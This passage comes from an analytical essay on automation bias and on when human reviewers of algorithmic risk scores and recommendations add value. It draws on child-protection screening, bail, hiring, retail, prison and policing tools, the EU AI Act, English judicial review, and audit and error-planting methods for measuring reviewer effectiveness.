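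Junior screeners agreed more closely with the score, but this didn't make them more vulnerable to the fault. For reports outside the mandatory range, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior staff, 15 among junior staff and 14 among temporary staff. On this evidence, newer staff corrected low scores as well as senior staff did, though De-Arteaga and colleagues' worry was reasonable. Junior screeners may simply have given a useful prediction a little more weight. The records list one screener for each case, but a supervisor made the final decision, so supervisors may also have evened out some differences between screeners.

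### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Critics feared that a tool trained on past decisions would worsen the county's treatment of Black families. Two later findings seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that staff reduced the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations. According to a summary by Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals of children from their homes. (Vaithianathan co-wrote both papers.) Cheng and colleagues' figures for the share of children whose families the county investigated suggest how both findings could be right.

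| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The last row describes a hypothetical policy of investigating only families with a score of 15 or more. The county says that it never lets the tool decide alone. Staff who had the tool produced a gap less than half as large as the one under that policy, and slightly smaller than the one staff produced before August 2016. Cheng and colleagues mainly compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, but measuring the tool's effect requires comparing staff with and without it.

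The size of the first result depends partly on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because that cut-off would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. It also gave the second-largest gap of the cut-offs they tried, though staff did better than the score alone at every cut-off. The change from 11.3 to 9 points is a before-and-after difference, so other changes in the county could have contributed. A county-commissioned evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) also found that the tool narrowed the gap in investigation rates, but the tool may have widened racial differences in accuracy.

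The fault can itself create a racial gap in this kind of data. It inflated the displayed scores of white families more often than those of Black families. As a result, staff were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same displayed score. The difference almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the fault. A researcher who knew only the displayed scores could have blamed the staff for the difference.

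The table also seems to contradict De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the county investigated no more reports than before. This may be because Cheng and colleagues counted children, not reports, and treated every outcome except a rejection as an investigation. They also found that supervisors overrode the mandatory default for 21% of children, while De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34% of reports. These percentages don't show that overriding declined, because one counts children and the other counts reports.

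A smaller gap doesn't show that staff's overrides improved decisions overall, since families may differ in how much help they need. Staff were also judging something different from what the tool predicted. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they cared about whether a child was safe now, while the tool made predictions up to two years ahead.

### Two studies of other tools

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided some of these problems by running a randomised trial of a different child protection tool. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, introducing the tool led to fewer injuries reported by hospitals and smaller racial and economic gaps in how often the agency intervened. Random assignment rules out most rival explanations, and hospital injuries are a more independent measure than foster care, which the agency helps to decide. The trial is better evidence that such tools can help children than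 anything from Allegheny, but it did not test the effect of watching or penalising staff who disagreed with the tool.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a tool in December 2021. Small teams met for an hour in the morning or afternoon to discuss up to four reports. Because of a technical limitation, only the morning teams could see the tool's score, so whether a team saw it was close to random. The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and set no mandatory default.

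The reported effects were small. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent some others to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They didn't investigate more high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan also looked for jumps in investigations where the score's label and colour changed, but found no effect at most steps. Investigations rose at the step from "high" to "very high", where the display turned red, but unexpectedly fell at the step from "very low" to "low". Nobody had told the teams that red meant they should investigate. Some may have treated it as a recommendation anyway, though that wouldn't explain the fall at the lower step.

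These findings are weaker than the design suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But they also say that unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning from afternoon decisions before the launch, which made that comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although average risk was the same. This raw difference runs against the claim that the score reduced investigations, and it may mean that the teams differed in other ways. The study is a working paper, and its small effects could easily change with a better analysis.

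Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma in the fading effect. A county can let staff ignore a tool, which may then make no difference, or it can push them to follow it. They suggest that the county investigate every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to, which is close to what Allegheny did. They worry less about automation bias in their county because a whole team discusses each report. Team discussion may help, but in the follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

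Allegheny had a default and its higher investigation rate for high-risk families lasted, while the western county had no default and its effects faded. The default may not explain this difference, because the counties also used different tools and organised the work differently. The flag may also not have caused the change in Allegheny.

Staff in Allegheny kept correcting the tool despite organisational pressure. They overrode about a third of the mandatory flags in the early years and were still disagreeing with scores in 2021, though some admitted to going along with scores they thought were wrong. None of these studies varied the pressure, so it is unknown how many more flags staff would have overridden without the meetings and the form. A county could test this by keeping the same tool and default and randomly assigning teams to two groups. Analysts would review only overrides in the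 first group, and the same number of decisions, drawn from both overrides and agreements, in the second. If the first group sent out more investigations that caseworkers, who can't see the score, judged unnecessary, the override-only review would be the likely cause.

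## When overriding the system makes decisions worse

Staff at the Allegheny hotline often had good reasons to depart from the score. But people also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. If most overrides do harm, an employer may be right to discourage them by requiring a form or having a supervisor question them. The best evidence for restricting overrides comes from studies of bail, hiring and retail.

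### Bail judges against their own algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again. The highest arrest score came with a recommendation to detain, and all lower arrest scores with a recommendation to release. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020 they did so in 18% of 37,855 cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

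A judge who jails more people may see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at spotting risk. To evaluate the overrides, Angelova and colleagues therefore held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those defendants with what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those low scorers had been jailed, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

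The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimated that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure is rough (the standard error is 14 points). By their estimate, releasing everyone would have led to misconduct in 14.7% of cases, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released.

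The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also had a stronger tendency, mentioned earlier, to become harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

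Because the release rate is fixed, this outcome measure can't show whether judges jailed too many people. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, since police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. The main measure counts a missed hearing the same as a violent offence, but when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

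The setting also favoured the algorithm. The city had built it from local cases and updated it several times. Judges generally decided from the report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had questioned the defendant for half an hour might have had more to add.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used the same online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The main outcome was how long new workers stayed, which matters because the first several weeks are paid training and half of workers leave within about 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

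Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one who remained unhired. Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time.

The study did not assign exceptions at random, and its data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this error is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Among applicants passed over for a red, greens stayed 14% longer than the red and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4% longer, a difference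 that could be due to chance.

Length of stay is only an indirect measure of how well someone works. Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. Those who stayed longer tended to produce more per hour, and the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. Neither measure covers teamwork, which these jobs didn't require. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers may have more useful knowledge about applicants for skilled jobs, and that limiting managers' discretion could demoralise them.

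### Two experiments with merchants

A randomised experiment avoids many of these doubts. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, but merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them on sale. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

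The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. But they raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. This is probably because newer products have little sales history for software to use, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

A later experiment had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain whose software set stock levels using a demand forecast. Merchants could change the forecast for some products but not others, and profit was 4.92% higher where they could. They were adjusting one input to the calculation instead of overruling its result, which may have limited the damage from a bad hunch. The experiments also involved different decisions, which may help explain the different results.

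Even a merchant who knows something useful adds some error of her own. If ε is the forecast's error and η is her adjustment, the variance of the error changes by

var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The first term is the noise she adds. The second is negative if her adjustments tend to offset the forecast's errors, and she makes the forecast less erratic only if that offset is larger than the noise. In Kesavan and colleagues' data, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768 (the figures are rounded).

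The gains varied widely across products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by their gross margin in the previous year and divided them into ten equal groups. Merchants' changes clearly raised profit in the top three groups, and the top group alone supplied about two-thirds of the net gain. The changes reduced profit in three of the lower groups, though the evidence for one of these is weak. Forbidding all changes would have eliminated the gain, but the gain would have been about 10% larger if merchants had made no changes in those three groups.

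Profit is close to what a retailer wants, but a trial can end before some losses appear, such as when a customer can't find a part and shops elsewhere the next year. Profit is a poor guide for a benefits office, where a wrong decision mostly harms the claimant.

### What a flat penalty removes

None of these studies tested a penalty for overriding. The bail study and the merchant experiments compared human decisions with what the software would do alone, and the hiring study compared managers who made many exceptions with those who made few. A penalty prevents only some overrides, so its value depends on which ones.

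A penalty for overriding the system means a worker must be more confident before she does so. This works well if people's most confident overrides are also the most likely to be right. But some people are confidently wrong, and a worker who checks less because of the penalty may never find an error she would have been sure about.

Suppose two caseworkers would each override 100 outputs a year, and a good override improves a decision as much as a bad one harms it. The skilled caseworker is right 80 times, for a net gain of 60 decisions. The unskilled one is right 30 times, for a net loss of 40. If a penalty stops half of each person's good overrides and half of their bad ones, the office loses 30 of the net gain and avoids 20 of the net loss, so it is worse off by 10 decisions.

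In an office with nine unskilled caseworkers for every skilled one, the same penalty would avoid a net loss of 180 and give up a gain of 30. The bail results look more like this office, so a blunt penalty could well have helped there, though it would still have suppressed useful overrides by the best judges. In Allegheny County, it could also have discouraged the hotline staff who departed from miscalculated scores.

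Skilled people are hard to identify, so it is difficult to let only them override the system. Angelova and colleagues found most estimates for individual judges in the bail study too imprecise to rate a particular judge reliably, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. Skill did persist to some extent, since a judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases. A retailer may find it easier to restrict overrides by type of product, because it can measure profit on every product, whereas a court never learns how the people it jailed would have behaved.

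### What an adherence rate can't show

Suppose software makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If staff override it 50 times, their adherence rate is 95% whether they caught every error or none.

| Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Staff who never overrode the system would have an adherence rate of 100% and make 50 wrong decisions, half as many as the group in the bottom row. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

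To tell these groups apart, an auditor needs to know the right answer in a sample of cases. She can then count how many wrong outputs staff accepted, which measures over-reliance, and how many right ones they overrode, which measures under-reliance. Accepting most of the wrong outputs would not by itself establish automation bias. The files may have contained nothing to expose the errors, or staff may have complied despite their doubts, as some of naviHealth's case managers did under an agreement target.

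The adherence rate is more informative alongside the software's error rate. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and staff overrode only 50 outputs, they must have accepted at least 150 wrong ones.

### Agreement rates in Spain and Poland

Critics of public-sector algorithms often cite high agreement rates as evidence that human oversight has failed. Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and the ratings inform decisions about parole and temporary leave. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, a justice department official, said that "validators", the staff who review each result, chose the same risk level as the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. His figure was an estimate made about eleven years after the launch, not a published count.

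Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, wrote that people seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default in most cases. The 95% figure is consistent with that claim but can't confirm it. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, said there was no inside data on how staff handle RisCanvi's suggestions.

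High agreement could have other causes. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner and rate them on up to 43 items before RisCanvi calculates a risk level, so a validator who accepts the result is partly agreeing with colleagues. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts, tends to be more lenient and is well regarded by prison officials, so some of the agreement may be justified. Eticas's audit found that many people who work with RisCanvi don't trust it. If that is right, some of them may be accepting ratings they doubt.

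The published error figures may make staff's agreement with RisCanvi look worse than it is. According to AlgorithmWatch, an official 2014 report gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, meaning that it rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, along with 43% of those who didn't. About 82% of the people with those ratings did not reoffend. These figures imply that roughly 11% of the prisoners reoffended, and that the rating and the outcome disagreed for about 410 people in every 1,000. If staff had changed only 50 ratings in 1,000, at least 360 of those mismatches would have remained.

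But those 360 aren't necessarily errors that anyone could have caught. A person rated medium risk who never reoffends may still have been a medium risk when staff approved the rating. The calculation also combines figures from different periods. Developers changed RisCanvi in 2016, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that Catalonia planned another update that year. An agreement rate leaves out anyone without a current rating. Ara reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

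Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a person accused of gender-based violence will attack the victim again. Commentators often say that officers agree with its ratings about 95% of the time. Desmarais describes a New York Times investigation that found VioGén had given a low-risk rating to a woman whose husband later murdered her. The case shows how much harm can follow a low rating, but an auditor would need to know what else the officers had learned to judge the police response. To judge the 95% agreement rate, the auditor would need to know how often VioGén's ratings were wrong given the evidence available, and whether the ratings officers changed were the wrong ones.

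Poland's profiling system, in use from 2014 to 2019, sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Critics commonly say that staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. If so, and if more than 1% of the profiles were wrong, some errors must have gone uncorrected. This is a stronger inference than the Spanish rates allow, and a serious concern for the people refused help. But we can't tell from it whether staff trusted the software, lacked time to check it or thought that changing a profile would cause them trouble.

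### When pressure to follow is defensible

Before discouraging overrides, an employer should measure the software's accuracy on its own cases. The city in the bail study had tested its algorithm on local defendants, but Houston's school district attached serious consequences to teachers' scores without ever auditing the scores. The employer also needs to know whether staff make better decisions than the software. A retailer can find out by letting the software decide for a random share of products. A benefits office could more safely ask independent reviewers to decide a sample of old files, then compare their answers with the software's recommendations and the staff's decisions.

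Pressure to follow the software's output is also easier to defend when workers have no useful information that the software lacks. A judge who reads a one-page report has less to add than a hotline screener who has just questioned the caller. What workers know can vary between cases in the same job, so the pressure should vary too. The car-parts retailer could discourage overrides on mature products and leave merchants free to use their judgement on growing ones.

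Staff then need a separate way to report faults, because software that is better on average can still make absurd mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing systems that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An employee who spots a price like that should be able to stop it without adding to her override count.

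The same arrangement would suit the housing office whose software relied on an old income figure. A caseworker who finds a newer payslip could correct the figure and run the recommendation again without penalty, even if the office discourages her from overruling the software on a hunch.

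## Making human review of AI outputs effective

A caseworker can correct an out-of-date income figure only if she has time to open the file, can see the newer payslip, has the authority to change the figure and won't be penalised for changing it. Human oversight is effective when reviewers catch and correct errors, and nominal when a reviewer is assigned but lacks any of these conditions. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies preparing for European AI rules often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show how much time she has for each file.

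*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective review. The reviewer must be able to do something to avert harm (causal power), know when to act and what to do (epistemic access), be in charge of her own actions (self-control), and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats staying focused on the task as part of self-control, which an excessive caseload could therefore undermine.

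The caseworker who knowingly signed a wrongful refusal had the power and knowledge to stop it but did not intend to. A quicker procedure and a more receptive manager might have changed that.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining the term. An agency can avoid the restrictions on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every output.

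Green argues that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make bad software easier to adopt. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or ignores people's circumstances, a government can reply that a human makes the final decision, which may satisfy the critics even though the tool hasn't improved. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who used the tool.

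Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. In another of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it can change some sentences, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do that.

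The claim that people can't review AI outputs effectively is too general. It fits the bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct, but hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges. He also argues that reviewers must check a system that predicts better than they do. This is a serious problem for a judge predicting whether a defendant will miss court, but much less so for a caseworker checking an income figure against a payslip, because she has better evidence than the software.

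Researchers also disagree about what reviewers need to know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* suggests that explanations of a system's outputs could help reviewers see when to intervene. Green cites experiments in which explanations didn't help people use predictions better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In the housing office, displaying the date of the income figure would probably help reviewers more than explaining how the software used the figure.

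Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is stronger, because it holds even if some reviewers catch errors, as long as an agency can adopt a tool without showing that its reviewers do. He would make agencies justify in writing using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This would delay good tools as well as bad ones, and the public could approve a poor justification. But the four conditions only describe effective review, and an office still needs evidence that it meets them.

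### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between providers, which develop them, and deployers, which use them. Article 14 covers the provider's part and is the one that names automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
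- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest aim. In the follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, explaining automation errors to students beforehand reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Article 14 requires more of deployers using systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

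The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties under that article, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

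Article 26 doesn't mention override targets or one-sided paperwork, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but the text doesn't settle the question.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible only on the provider, when the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and partly has organisational causes. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a manager from criticising staff who act on it. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect breaches to be hard to prove, because it is often difficult to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard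 for when a reviewer is sufficiently aware of automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, asylum and ranking job applicants (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

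Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private company that installs applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply with Article 26 for that software. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even for these older systems. The amendments also weaken a separate duty on AI literacy, so employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

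### Officials who surrender their discretion

English law already limits how far a public official may defer to a computer. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body reached its decision lawfully, not whether the decision was the best one. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing rules that could apply.

One rule, which Zerilli and colleagues also cite, forbids officials from fettering their discretion. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister lost because his policy effectively let the agriculture minister decide a planning case, and an official who leaves decisions to software could lose for the same reason. Officials must also take account of relevant considerations, such as a payslip in the file. They must take reasonable steps to find out the facts, under a duty of inquiry associated with the *Tameside*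 case (1977).

Courts had not yet applied these rules to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote. If an official ignored a claimant's payslip, the claimant could perhaps win without proving why. It would be much harder to show that a whole office defers too readily to recommendations. The claimant would need detailed data on how often officials depart from them, which the government may not collect or publish. A high adherence rate alone would prove little.

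Kazim and Tomlinson also warn against assuming automation bias wherever an official works with a machine. In one of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, Dutch civil servants were less likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This may be because the Netherlands had just had a scandal over an algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claimants.

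Judicial review can correct an individual injustice, but the claimant must discover it and go to court. Even a successful case may not change an office's practices. People in Australia won appeals against Robodebt debts in 2017, but the government kept calculating debts the same way for two more years.

### Two services, nearly the same machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University, describes three levels at which an organisation can reduce automation bias, including the user and the technical design. Users may misunderstand what a system can do, like drivers who expect too much of Tesla's Autopilot. The design also affects how people use a system. Airbus planes prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing planes warn pilots but let them go past the limits. Kahn and colleagues regard both designs as effective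 when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains changes to pilots.

At the organisational level, the US Army and US Navy have used similar air-defence systems very differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can identify a target and fire without human input, though a person can intervene.

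| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement by default | A preference for human decisions |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged quick reactions | Warnings that identification equipment could fail |
| Staffing | Operators supervised a largely automatic process | Several qualified sailors helped to identify a target |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had confirmed the attack on the wrong target. The Army's doctrine and training contributed, but an official review also blamed Patriot's displays and software.

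The Navy's approach didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They failed to use correct information from the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias.

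The comparison shows how much an organisation can change without buying different equipment, but it can't show which approach is safer, because a handful of disasters is too few to compare. The Army also had reason to favour speed, because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is poor evidence of how the ship's crew had trained.

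People should sometimes leave a task almost entirely to the software. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The computer sets the plane's angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch. Similarly, an office that has tested its software thoroughly might let it finish simple cases and have people review only the rest.

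### Deciding before seeing the output

Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision of their own. Deciding first makes them look at the evidence before they see a recommendation. Allegheny's screeners did something similar, since they had to question the caller whatever the score was.

People can abandon a correct first answer after seeing the software's output, especially if they have heard that the software is very accurate. They can also keep a wrong first answer when the software is right.

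The main drawback is the time this takes. In the earlier example of an office with 600 cases a day, fully deciding every case first would use up the time the software saves. Deciding a random tenth of cases this way would take ten hours. Staff in a hurry could also defeat the purpose by entering a careless first answer and then accepting the recommendation.

### Review time and equal paperwork

To protect review time, an employer has to base caseloads on how long a proper check takes and keep to them when work builds up. In the same office, tripling the number of proper checks would mean paying for two and a half more jobs.

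The experiments discussed earlier provide only indirect and mixed evidence that giving reviewers more time helps. Extra time doesn't help if the file contains no evidence of the error, or if managers fill that time with other work. Disabling the "approve" button for two minutes would be a poor substitute for extra time, because staff can wait without reading the file.

Employers can also require the same documentation for agreeing as for overriding, so that paperwork no longer discourages overriding. In the earlier example of an office with an accepted excuse and an override form, this would lower the caseworker's threshold for overriding from about 86% to 71%. It would stay above 50% because the excuse still protects her when she agrees.

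Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would limit the time required to about two hours a day. It is less clear whether this would make decisions more accurate. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Staff may also paste the same sentence into every file.

### Auditing the outputs that staff accepted

Auditing accepted outputs can expose cases where a caseworker wrongly agreed with the software, which weakens the caseworker's excuse for deferring to it. An experienced colleague decides a random sample of the accepted cases again, without seeing the software's recommendation or the original decision, because they might defer to either one.

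Auditing enough cases to change people's incentives would take a lot of staff time. Suppose wrongly following the software carries a penalty of 40 units, but the office discovers only one such mistake in ten, so a caseworker expects an average penalty of 4 units per mistake. To raise that to 10 units, the office would have to discover one mistake in four. If audits catch every mistake in the files they cover and the existing routes still reveal one in ten, the office would have to audit a sixth of all accepted outputs. With 570 accepted outputs a day, that means 95 files and about 16 hours of work a day.

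A small audit can measure how many errors get through. If an auditor checks 100 accepted outputs and finds no mistakes, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong. Evidence is mixed on whether audits would also make staff more careful. Accountability for accuracy reduced students' errors in a flight simulation but had no significant effect on airline pilots. Audits can fail if the auditor is reluctant to criticise colleagues, or if the manager who bought the software can ignore the results.

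### Planting errors to measure detection

When the software is usually right, random audits find few errors, so they take a long time to show how well reviewers catch them. An office can find out faster by planting errors, as *Bias in the Loop* did. The office inserts wrong outputs into the reviewers' normal work, makes sure each file contains evidence of the mistake, and counts how many the reviewers catch.

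Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 40%. With so few errors, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval (using Wilson's method, a standard calculation for proportions) runs from about 28% to 54%. If the software makes 30 real errors a day and reviewers detect them at the same rate, about 18 will get through each day, with a range of about 14 to 22 based on the interval.

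Suppose the office then gives reviewers more time, and they catch 30 of another 50 planted errors. The detection rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1 point to 39, so the office can be fairly confident that detection improved, but not by how much. If the original test had used 200 planted errors and reviewers had caught 80, the interval around the 40% detection rate would have been narrower, from 33% to 47%. These calculations treat each planted error as an independent trial, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few very good or very poor reviewers handled most of the errors.

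The office must also count how many correct outputs reviewers overturn, since someone who rejects everything will catch all 50 errors. If the software records which documents people open, the test can also help explain why reviewers missed errors. For example, the records would show whether a reviewer who approved a wrongful refusal had opened the payslip. If they had, a confidential interview could then establish whether they misread it or were afraid to object.

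Reviewing 50 planted cases at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, plus the time needed to write realistic errors. The test will overstate how often staff catch errors if the planted errors are too obvious, or if staff recognise the planted files, because they will then take more care than usual. A planted refusal could also reach a real claimant, so the office should use copies of closed cases and block any letters. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and managers shouldn't use a handful of planted cases to rank individuals.

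### Reporting faults and stopping the system

A caseworker who notices a wrong income figure can correct it for one applicant, but reporting it could help everyone with the same fault in their file. Staff can report errors more safely if the reports go to someone who didn't approve buying the system, and if they don't count towards an override total. That person also has to reply, as some staff in Allegheny stopped sending feedback because they usually heard nothing back. Colleen Taylor's objections to Robodebt show that even a clear and correct report can achieve nothing if the people receiving it don't want to act.

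Reports take time to investigate, and some will be mistaken or even malicious, so the office should check each one against the files before changing the software. A manager's promise not to punish reports also fails to protect an employee if the manager then gives her a poor appraisal for missing her quota that week.

If a report reveals a serious fault, the office may need the vendor's help to test the system and must be able to stop using it. A contract can guarantee access to the data needed to check individual results, allow independent tests after every update, and let the buyer suspend the system without paying a penalty. Houston's school district lacked such access when it used secret scores to judge teachers. Vendors may charge more for these rights or refuse them, and a right to test is of little use if nobody in the office has the skills to do it.

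A right to suspend the system can be just as useless. The office with 600 cases a day cut its staff time to 20 hours a day when it bought the software. Without the software, each case takes ten minutes again, so the remaining staff can decide only 120 a day and the backlog grows by 480. A manager facing that backlog will be tempted to keep a faulty system running, even if the contract or Article 26 allows her to suspend it. For suspension to be realistic, the office has to keep more trained staff than it normally needs, or arrange in advance for others to take over the urgent cases.
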